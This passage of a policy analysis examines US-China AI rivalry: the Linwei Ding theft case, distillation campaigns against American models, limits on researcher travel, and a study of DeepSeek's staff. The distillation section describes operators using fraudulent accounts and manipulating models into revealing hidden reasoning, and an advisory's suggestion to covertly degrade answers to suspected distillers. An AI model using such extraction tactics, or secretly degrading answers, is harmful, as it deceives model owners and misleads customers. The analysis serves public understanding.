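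Fewer than ten people received the emails, and other groups may well be going after American technology. The emails are therefore not enough evidence to conclude that China now cares more about American policy than about the technology.

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

One Google engineer took far more than either group is known to have obtained. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and US permanent resident, joined Google in 2019 to work on software for its data centres. Between May 2022 and spring 2023, he copied confidential files to a personal cloud account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* puts the total at 1,255 documents, or an estimated 14,000 pages.

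Accounts differ on how much of this was secret. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* reports more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports only 105 pages, perhaps because someone mistook documents for pages.

The trade secrets were about the supercomputers Google uses to train and run its AI models. They covered the design of Google's own AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. None of the charges involved model weights.

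This information could help a Chinese company get more out of the chips it has. It would do less to relieve the chip shortage, since a design is of little use without a factory that can make the chip. The secrets would also have interested Google's American competitors. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) notes that some of the blueprints were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft.

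Ding began copying files at about the time Rongshu, a young Chinese company, was trying to recruit him as its chief technology officer. He went to China in late October 2022 and stayed for almost five months, meeting investors to raise money for Rongshu. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, and became its chief executive. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said Ding did not tell Google about either company. They also said he had an intern use his Google badge while he was promoting Zhisuan in China, so that he would seem to be at the office.

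Google seems to have become suspicious only at the end of 2023. Ding still worked there in December, some 19 months after the first upload. According to Courthouse News, he then downloaded the files to his own computer as Google began to close in on him. He resigned less than two weeks later. A limit on outgoing data would hardly have slowed him.

At Ding's trial, the defence argued that many Google employees and contractors could see the documents, and that nobody had shown that he used them commercially. The jury was not persuaded. But if the defence was right about access, many other people could have taken the same files.

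### Trade secret theft and economic espionage

The US Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes. For theft of trade secrets (section 1832), prosecutors must show that the thief meant the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner. For economic espionage (section 1831), they must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. This benefit can be strategic, tactical or reputational as well as economic. Theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison per count, and economic espionage up to 15.

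Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024, with four counts of theft. In February 2025, they sorted the secrets into seven categories and charged him with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each category, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*.

Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage charges, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored the theft and that he had never passed the secrets on. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the law requires neither, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). Economic espionage can therefore include thefts that no state requested.

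Chhabria let the charges go ahead mainly because an internal memo showed that Ding's company was offering its services to public universities and city governments in China. He was already sceptical of the broader theory that Ding wanted to help China's national AI effort, and thought it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state rather than himself.

On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts. The Justice Department called it the first American conviction for economic espionage related to AI. But on 20 August, Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and let the seven theft convictions stand.

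The espionage case failed because of timing. Prosecutors had told the jury that the thefts took place between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that Ding wanted to work with state-controlled bodies dated from September 2023 or later. Chhabria did not think a jury could infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in the autumn.

The prosecutors replied that Ding could have had the plan from the start, and that his download in December 2023 was part of the same crime. By December he clearly hoped to work with state bodies. But the prosecutors had not argued at trial that the download was itself a theft, and Chhabria would not let them add the argument afterwards. The same facts might have supported a conviction if the prosecutors had presented them differently to the jury.

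On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and spend two years under supervision after his release (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The sentencing guidelines suggested no more than six months, which Chhabria considered too little. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement.

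Ding is appealing. The State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions add little to the evidence against him because a government can impose them without proving anything to a jury.

### Whether the Chinese state directed the theft

The public evidence suggests that it did not. Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in it. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as saying that Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023.

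The prosecutors were trying to prove a benefit to the Chinese state, so they had a strong reason to present evidence of a handler, a payment or an instruction if they had any they could use in open court. State direction remains possible because they may have kept some intelligence secret. Chhabria's descriptions of the theft don't settle the question either. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the phrase "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" from his August ruling, which does not sound like the work of an intelligence service. But at the sentencing he spoke of a "systematic, brazen effort".

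On the scale of evidence, the theft gets grade 1, subject to the appeal, and the idea that Beijing ordered it gets grade 5. Even the January verdict would not have raised that second grade much, since the jury did not have to find that a state was involved. But a conviction for theft alone doesn't rule out a state's involvement, because prosecutors who can't reveal how they know about it may charge only theft.

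If Zhisuan had built a supercomputer for a state-controlled customer, China's AI programme might have gained about as much as if a ministry had planned the theft. But the threat of retaliation, which might persuade a ministry to stop stealing, will do little to deter an engineer who wants to get rich.

### Talent programmes

In late 2023 Ding applied for a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai. Such plans offer funding and investment to people who come to China and contribute to its economy and technology. He promised in his application to help raise China's computing infrastructure to the international level.

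This kind of recruitment is not inherently suspicious, since many governments pay to attract foreign scientists. If an engineer at an American laboratory resigns to join such a programme abroad and uses the skills she has learned, she has made an ordinary career move. If she keeps her job and hides the new one, she is probably breaking her contract. If she also takes confidential files for her new employer's profit, she is stealing trade secrets, and if she knows that a foreign government will benefit, she is committing economic espionage. If an official secretly arranges for her to bring the files, the state is engaged in espionage too.

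A state may never need to ask anyone to steal secrets. If a programme gives the most money to applicants who promise the most advanced technology, some of them will steal to keep their promises. Officials who suspect this and ask no questions are tolerating theft, though outsiders would find that tolerance very hard to prove.

Ding's case only partly fits this pattern. He had finished uploading the files months before he applied, so the application can't have led to the uploads, although the prospect of government money may have encouraged him. Membership of a talent programme is weak evidence of espionage by itself, and governments that treat it as proof will put many innocent researchers under suspicion.

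### The charges against Pangang

The US Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, which prosecuted Ding, also brought an economic espionage case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, and three of its subsidiaries. The case had nothing to do with AI. On 13 July 2026, after 15 years, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the charges permanently, and the judge agreed the same day, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. Ding's trial court proceedings ended the same summer.

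The dismissal doesn't settle whether Pangang did what the prosecutors alleged. The company is still presumed innocent, and the government can't bring the same charges again.

Prosecutors failed to prove a link to a foreign state in Ding's case. That link should have been much easier to show for a Chinese state-owned company, but the FBI can't arrest a company in China or search its offices, while it could arrest Ding in California.

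## Copying a model through its own answers

Distillation lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities without stealing a file or recruiting an insider. The rival asks the model, known as the teacher, a very large number of questions and trains its own model, the student, on the answers.

Distillation is lawful in itself. Laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, as Anthropic notes in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The US government accuses Chinese companies of distilling American models secretly and against the owners' terms.

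### What a student learns from a teacher

The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation, describes a small example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They had to obtain each answer only once and could reuse it in any number of training runs, which appeals to developers short of compute.

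Answers are more useful for training if they include the teacher's reasoning, because the student can then learn the method as well as the result. American companies therefore try to hide their models' raw reasoning. A developer can also have the teacher grade the student's work, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did with Claude, or have it invent tasks for the student to practise on.

Distillation can pass on selected skills, such as coding or using software tools, but not everything the teacher can do. Asia Times reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, conceded in an April 2026 memorandum that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". He added that they can still appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost. The student also needs its own first round of training, which takes a lot of compute. In Lin Feng's *US Curbs On Overseas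 Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that measures against distillation mainly affect post-training.

The teacher's safeguards probably don't carry over, because a developer who wants useful answers has little reason to train on refusals.

Limits on outgoing data help protect weights but do little to prevent this kind of copying, because the company sells the answers. Sixteen million answers of 750 words each would take up about 80 gigabytes, or 4% of the size of the illustrative 2-terabyte model.

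### The accusations of 2026

American suspicions date back to at least early 2025, when David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Newsday. In 2026 the accusers began to give details. In the table, an "exchange" is one request and the model's answer, and CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

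| Date in 2026 | Accuser | Accused | Alleged activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Staff got round access limits to collect answers |
| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | Over 150,000, 3.4 million and 13 million exchanges respectively |
| 23 April | White House | Unnamed foreign entities, mainly in China | Campaigns using tens of thousands of proxy accounts |
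| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June |
| 8 September | NSA, FBI and CISA | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai | Billions of tokens taken since late 2024 |
| September | Anthropic | Seven Chinese laboratories | Over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba alone between May and July |
| 30 September | OpenAI | People associated with Moonshot AI, for the core of a campaign | 16,000 requests in two days aimed at hidden reasoning |

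Just Security reports what OpenAI told the House committee on China in February. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) summarises Anthropic's letter accusing Alibaba. The two figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together.

DeepSeek is the best known of the accused companies, but it accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges Anthropic reported in February. However, Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July.

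According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, Anthropic said the Chinese company Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot allegedly presented Claude's answers as those of its own model, Kimi, and also used them for training.

None of the six companies in the September advisory responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Moonshot has separately denied that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations in April "pure slander", and in September a spokesman, Liu Chang, called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

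### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic's accusations belong in grade 3. The company says it identified the laboratories from internet addresses, technical infrastructure and data attached to the requests. In Moonshot's case, this data matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check most of this without Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. It also uses the accusations to argue for tighter chip controls.

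OpenAI's account supports part of Anthropic's, since both companies name Moonshot and describe attempts to extract hidden reasoning. But OpenAI was unsure whether all the operators it saw worked for the same party, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

The September advisory gets grade 2 for its claims about the companies. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies list the American models each company targeted and the skills it wanted. The agencies drew partly on industry disclosures, so the advisory is not fully independent confirmation. For example, they report that MiniMax redirected its requests within 24 hours of a new Claude model's release, which Anthropic had already said in February.

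Some of the best evidence that Chinese developers distil American models comes from their own papers. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. Such papers don't show that anyone used fake accounts.

A team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences also got Alibaba's Qwen-Max to identify itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 to name OpenAI as its creator, according to the Jamestown Foundation. This is weaker evidence of copying, because a model could learn those names from the large amount of text by American chatbots on the public internet.

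### Whether distillation is espionage

In a report, the House committee on China asks Congress to have the Commerce Department "treat model extraction as industrial espionage", according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The case for treating large-scale distillation as state competition has four premises: Chinese companies take abilities the owners protect, they use deception, they take enough to matter, and the Chinese state either directs them or willingly allows it.

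The claim that the abilities are protected holds best for hidden reasoning, which OpenAI encrypts and withholds from users. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says the operators manipulated the models into revealing this reasoning, without breaking the encryption or getting into a database. Ordinary answers are much less protected. The company sells them to customers, and the main barrier to training a competing model on them is its terms of use. A customer who breaks those terms has not necessarily obtained a secret.

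Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026) explains that, under existing American law, prosecutors would struggle to reach suspects abroad with computer fraud charges, or to link the answers a company collected to the abilities of its model in a trade secret case. At Linwei Ding's trial, by contrast, prosecutors could point to the files he had copied.

There is good evidence of deception. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it found a single network that controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. But Uren points out that Chinese professors, students, programmers and hobbyists also buy access through this grey market, at 70% to 90% below official prices. Some resellers sell records of their customers' conversations to model developers. A laboratory can buy these records without deceiving the American company itself, although it may well know that the seller did.

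The evidence is weakest for the state's role. The advisory says the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction. The claim of awareness therefore gets only grade 4, although the same advisory makes better-supported claims about the companies.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, government documents and other records. It found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but it found no instruction in the government documents for companies to distil American models. One person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Chinese developers had recently asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins. Their question suggests that the ministry had not ordered the collection.

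Anthropic's evidence also counts against central direction. The forwarded requests included material from a Chinese police case-management system. In another request, someone Anthropic thought was probably affiliated with China's military asked whether an individual tracked across hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally. If the Chinese state had planned the operation, it would probably have kept such material off an American company's servers.

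It is more plausible that Beijing tolerates the practice. The State Department sent Beijing a formal protest in April, and US Commerce officials raised the matter again with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The regulators defended distillation as standard practice and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Most of the exchanges Anthropic has reported took place after the April protest, when Beijing already knew about the accusations. However, Beijing may not believe them, or may not think the conduct is wrong.

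On this evidence, the campaigns look like commercial copying that the Chinese government benefits from and probably tolerates. They are not espionage as defined here, because nobody has shown that the companies acted for the state.

### The objection that American companies did the same

American companies trained their models on other people's work, including pirated books and articles copied from the web. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* raises this objection to their complaints about distillation. It also cites a South China Morning Post report that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for one of its models.

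The two kinds of conduct differ partly because Moonshot publishes Kimi K2.5's weights, so an American company can use the model without fake accounts. An author whose pirated book ended up in a training set, however, has a complaint much like Anthropic's, and arguably a stronger one, since the author never offered the book to the AI company. The objection doesn't excuse the fake accounts, but it makes it hard for American companies to argue that learning from someone's work without permission is always theft.

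### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

Estimates of distillation's importance mostly come from people with an interest in the answer, and none of the sources below has published a measurement. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic says Chinese advances depend on it "in significant part", and the advisory describes it as the core of the companies' strategy.

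ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories would lag American ones by 13 to 14 months if they had no American advances to follow. The actual lag is six to nine months, so everything they copy or read shortens it by about four to eight months. Distillation can account for only part of that reduction, which makes the figure a rough upper limit on its effect.

The advisory's best-known example shows how hard it is to be more precise. The agencies call DeepSeek's widely cited $5.6 million training cost for V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. They may be right, but they don't say what that data would have cost. Most of the American models they list as DeepSeek's targets, such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, also came out after the original V3 was released in December 2024, so they could have helped only with later versions.

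The agencies also say that Moonshot used answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, while Moonshot credits changes to the model's architecture. Both could be true, because a better architecture can improve the first round of training, and distillation can improve post-training.

### The American response

In his April memorandum, Kratsios promised to share information with companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) compares these measures to the ineffective steps Washington took during 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft. In June, Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from theft, including by distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models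 from China*.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information to help detect distillation. They have also blocked some ways of extracting their models' hidden reasoning. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, outside researchers extracted hidden reasoning from all three companies' models in early July but could no longer do so after reporting the problem.

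The September advisory also recommends that companies secretly give worse answers to suspected distillers. This could spoil the training data without alerting the people who collect it. But companies will sometimes suspect the wrong customer, who will pay for worse answers and have no way of knowing.

The US government has been more reluctant to punish companies. In mid-June it was preparing to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but held back to avoid raising tensions with China. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for distillation that amounts to theft. China has threatened countermeasures if the US uses the accusations as a pretext to contain Chinese AI.

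The proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would have the government identify offenders and consider sanctions against them. Huxiu reported in July that the House had passed it, but in mid-November Hansen (2026) was still calling for its passage in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Another bill, from October, would develop federal guidance on distillation, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

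Uren considers chip controls the most effective tool Washington has. A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. A week later, Reuters reported that Z.ai's next flagship model, due in November, was behind schedule, and one source said the rule could delay its release until 2027.

The rule will make it harder to find out how much distillation mattered. Chinese laboratories are losing access to American models' answers and to rented chips at almost the same time, so either loss could explain a slowdown. If American companies had only blocked distillation, a slowdown would have been some evidence that the laboratories depended on it.

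## Controlling where researchers may go

Export rules can stop chips at the border, but researchers who cross it take years of tacit knowledge with them. China and the United States therefore both restrict the movement of AI experts within their reach, using travel advice, exit bans, visa refusals, questioning and sometimes criminal charges.

Some of these measures keep a state's own experts at home, which protects its secrets and stops a rival from hiring them. Others deny experts to a rival, and their effects depend heavily on the method. If the United States refuses a visa to a Chinese graduate student, the student cannot learn in American laboratories but can still work for a Chinese company. If it stops a Chinese researcher from going home, Chinese companies lose the researcher, but the researcher may continue to learn American secrets. A government will therefore want to keep foreign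 researchers out if it worries mostly about secrets, but will want them to come and stay if it worries mostly about talent.

### China's limits on its own experts

In early 2025 Chinese authorities advised leading AI founders and researchers not to visit the United States because of worries about data leaks, technology theft and poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*. The Wall Street Journal also reported a fear that Washington might use executives as bargaining chips, as many in China believe it did when Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief at the request of the United States in 2018. In March 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

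The advice has since become a requirement for some people. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times in May 2026, reports that founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad. China has long had such rules for nuclear scientists, prominent academics and managers of state companies, but has rarely applied them to people at private companies. Officials choose people by their importance to the country, not just by seniority or employer.

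In September the government extended the rule to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). An executive whose family has to stay behind has a strong reason to come back. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the industry ministry did not respond to either. Nobody has published the number of people affected.

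A separate, public regulation has been in force since 15 September. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), allows the commerce ministry and other central departments to bar citizens from leaving the country if they break export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. Other exit bans in the same article last between six months and three years, but this one has no stated limit. Officials must explain a ban in writing unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation, an exception that could cover many AI cases.

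Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, read the article as requiring an actual violation and as not allowing officials to stop people from leaving the country solely because of their occupation or employer. If they are right, the regulation can't be the legal basis for the approval rule that Bloomberg describes. That rule may instead work through employers. Song and Guan note that internal travel approval and custody of passports are legally distinct from an exit ban that border officers enforce.

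The official account, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), says the regulation protects travellers' rights as well as national security. But Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, says in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that only actual cases will show outsiders how broadly Beijing applies the rules. As of 6 November, the consultancy TIMEWELL (2026) had found no reported use of the technology clause.

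### The founders of Manus

Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), moved from Beijing to Singapore in 2025. That December, the American company Meta announced it was buying Manus for $2 billion. Chinese authorities said they would review the deal because Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology, according to Fortune (2026).

In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned two of Manus's founders, who lived in Singapore, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible violations of investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country. Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes this to three people who spoke to the Financial Times. According to The American Bazaar (2026), Meta maintained that its purchase of the company "complied fully with applicable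 law".

In April Chinese regulators demanded that Meta undo the deal. By June Meta had cut Manus off from its internal data, and Manus's founders were looking into raising about $1 billion towards buying the company back, according to The Straits Times' *Meta starts unwinding Manus deal by splitting operations, data*.

The exit ban may have started as routine procedure, since Beijing often bars people under investigation from leaving China. It still gave the government leverage over a company that had moved abroad. But Manus's staff had already moved into Meta's Singapore offices, and Meta can't give back whatever it learned from them. Other Chinese founders may decide to leave earlier and not return for meetings.

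### American prosecutions and visa rules

The US Justice Department ran its China Initiative from November 2018 to February 2022 to fight Chinese economic espionage. In December 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases with 148 defendants, nearly 90% of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, partly because some were abroad where the police could not arrest them and some cases were still open.

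Prosecutors had an especially poor record against academics, whom they mostly accused of hiding ties to China. A judge acquitted a University of Tennessee engineer in 2021, prosecutors dropped their case against an MIT professor in 2022, and an appeals court threw out a University of Kansas chemist's last remaining conviction in 2024. A jury did convict a Harvard chemist of lying about his Chinese funding. When the department ended the initiative, it said that it had found no bias in the prosecutions but that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias.

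Visa policy has since become the broader tool, though an inconsistent one. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States would "aggressively revoke" visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. In August President Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students, more than twice the number then enrolled. In September his administration put a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which many technology companies use to hire foreign specialists. The fee applied to every nationality and made foreign AI researchers more expensive to hire.

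### The death of Wang Danhao

Wang Danhao, a 31-year-old Chinese researcher at the University of Michigan, died in March 2026, shortly after US officials questioned him. He developed semiconductor materials and did not work on AI.

Two Department of Homeland Security employees spoke with Wang for about half an hour on 18 March, according to a university police report summarised in World Journal's *警證實DHS詢問密大中國研究員*. One of them told the police that Wang had been willing to answer further questions. The report does not give their questions or the reason for the interview. Wang met a lawyer the next morning and told an acquaintance that the lawyer did not consider the matter serious. He died that night after a fall in a university building. Atwood's *Chinese researcher dies after alleged questioning by feds* reports that campus police investigated a "possible act of self harm". The Chinese embassy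 said he had died by suicide.

China's foreign ministry described the questioning as "hostile" and protested to Washington. Its consulate in Chicago called for a full investigation and an end to discriminatory law enforcement against Chinese scholars. The FBI said only that it neither confirms nor denies investigations of individuals, according to Hindustan Times' *Who was Danhao Wang?*.

The police report establishes that the interview took place. China has published no evidence that it was hostile, so that accusation gets grade 4. The American government has given no public account that would settle the matter. Outsiders also cannot know why Wang died, since suicide rarely has a single cause.

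*What happened before Chinese scientist Wang Danhao took his life* (Ling, 2026) cites an unnamed lawyer who said that Wang had already secured a university post in Hefei and planned to return to China in May. If so, the questioning did not cause his decision to leave the United States, though it may still influence others. Advocates told CBS News that they saw the case as part of a broader pattern (*Investigation underway after Chinese researcher at University of Michigan found dead*).

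### Could Washington have delayed DeepSeek?

The best data on whether such measures could change the competition come from *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a study of DeepSeek's staff. Zegart and Johnston searched OpenAlex, a database of research publications, for the people credited on the company's first five papers and found the institutional histories of 201 people.

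| Group | Researchers |
|---|---|
| All with a known history | 201 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 |
| At a US institution at some point | 49 |
| At a US institution for just one year | 31 |
| Still listed at a US institution in 2025 | 15 |

In *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?*, Frazier (2025) infers that the United States could have delayed DeepSeek by monitoring these roughly 50 people and impeding their return to China. He says he is not endorsing the tactic.

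The inference holds only if the researchers returned, and at most 34 of the 49 could have, since 15 still listed a US institution. The count of 49 may itself be too high. The US institutions in the study include a children's hospital, a cancer centre and several drug companies, which suggests that the database sometimes confused DeepSeek's researchers with other people of the same name.

American officials would also have had to identify future DeepSeek researchers before they left. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, so anyone who went home earlier had no connection with it yet. More than 270,000 Chinese students were in the United States in 2023-24, according to Michigan Public (2025). If 27,000 of them had been in relevant fields, including all 34 future DeepSeek researchers, officials using a test that caught 90% of the 34 and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would have stopped about 31 future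 DeepSeek researchers and 270 other students. No test that good exists, and the 34 were probably not all in the country at the same time.

Officials would then have had to hold people who had committed no crime. The US government did this in 1950 to Tsien Hsue-shen, a Chinese rocket scientist in California whom it suspected of communism. It barred him from leaving until 1955, then let him go to China, where he led the country's missile programme. The ban delayed his return, but he had already lived in the United States for 15 years when it began and might have stayed if the government had not treated him as a suspect.

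Finally, the loss would have had to slow DeepSeek down. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, losing 34 of 201 would have stretched 12 months of work to about 14.4. The delay would have been shorter if DeepSeek had hired replacements, or longer if some of the people it lost were irreplaceable. Some evidence suggests that the researchers with US experience mattered more than average. Other scientists had cited their work about twice as often as the whole group's, and eight of them were among the 31 people who had worked on all five papers. But most researchers with US experience had spent only a year there, and many could probably have done similar work without it.

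Stopping the returnees might have delayed DeepSeek by a couple of months for each year of work, and only if American officials had been extraordinarily good at identifying them. Other Chinese laboratories would still have advanced.

A June 2026 update by the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known histories, 145 had worked or studied only in China, so no American travel ban could have applied to them. Another 80 had some US experience, and most of those are now in China.

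The update concludes that the United States has a problem keeping the researchers it trains. DeepSeek's staff are a poor sample for judging this because they all contributed to a Chinese company's papers, which mostly excludes people who settled in the United States. The finding Qian cites, that 87 of 100 researchers of Chinese origin stayed, doesn't have this bias. The DeepSeek data are better evidence for the other conclusion, that China can train excellent AI researchers by itself.

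### Whether restrictions backfire

China's travel restrictions may keep its leading AI researchers at home but push some of the next generation to leave. Bloomberg warned in May that the rules could make it harder for the country's AI companies to recruit and retain staff, and that engineers with global ambitions may go abroad earlier in their careers, before they are important enough to need permission. Nobody has yet published figures that show this happening.

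Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in 2021 and 2022 for *Caught in the Crossfire*. They found that 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, and many who think about leaving never do. But the researchers also found that departures rose after the China Initiative began. The pandemic and better jobs in China probably explain part of the increase.

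In its summary of the DeepSeek study, the Hoover Institution warns that visa restrictions on Chinese students could speed up China's own training of talent while reducing American influence. In *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025), Zegart and Johnston recommend that the United States compete harder to attract and retain researchers. It would then not need to identify future DeepSeek employees, since it would gain from any good researcher who stayed.

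Defenders of tighter controls reply that openness has risks too. A report by House Republicans found that hundreds of millions of dollars in federal funding had gone to research that ultimately helped China advance in AI, semiconductors and nuclear weapons, according to an Associated Press story carried by Michigan Public. Investigators have accused a former University of Michigan researcher of describing modest jobs on visa applications while being publicly known in China for military drones (Terrill, 2026, *Former University of Michigan researcher accused of hiding Chinese military drone ties*). FBI director Kash Patel said in a US Department of Justice statement that "academic research cannot excuse illegal activity" when prosecutors charged three Chinese scholars in a case about smuggled biological material.

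These are good reasons to check visa applications and prosecute people who lie on them, though the drone and smuggling cases began as accusations and neither is about AI. They are much weaker reasons to revoke visas by nationality or field of study. Linwei Ding, who stole Google's trade secrets, was a permanent resident with a job, so rules for students would not have stopped him.

Defenders can also point out that most established researchers of Chinese origin stayed through the China Initiative and its aftermath. The chilling effect may be stronger on people who have not yet arrived. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, an analyst at the Singapore research school RSIS, expects elite researchers and founders to keep finding ways to move, while students, mid-career engineers and young entrepreneurs become less mobile. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li says. That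 would protect some secrets on both sides, but American laboratories would lose the know-how that Chinese researchers bring.

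## Killing scientists to slow a programme: the record and the argument

A state that can neither recruit a rival's experts nor stop them from working may consider killing them. People who worry about such attacks on AI researchers usually point to nuclear scientists, whom states have captured, threatened and killed since the Second World War.

### From Heisenberg to Iraq

In autumn 1942 the physicists Victor Weisskopf and Hans Bethe proposed kidnapping Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist, because they feared he was working on an atomic bomb for Hitler. William Tobey (2020), a former US nonproliferation official, describes how this grew into a plot to kill him. In December 1944 the American intelligence officer Moe Berg attended a lecture by Heisenberg in Zurich with a pistol in his pocket. Berg had orders to put Heisenberg out of action if he gave any sign that Germany was close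 to a bomb. Heisenberg gave no such sign, and Berg did not shoot him.

Germany was nowhere near building an atomic bomb. Several Manhattan Project scientists had studied with Heisenberg, yet Tobey notes that they tended to overestimate his role. An intelligence service that knows its targets only from a distance can easily make worse mistakes.

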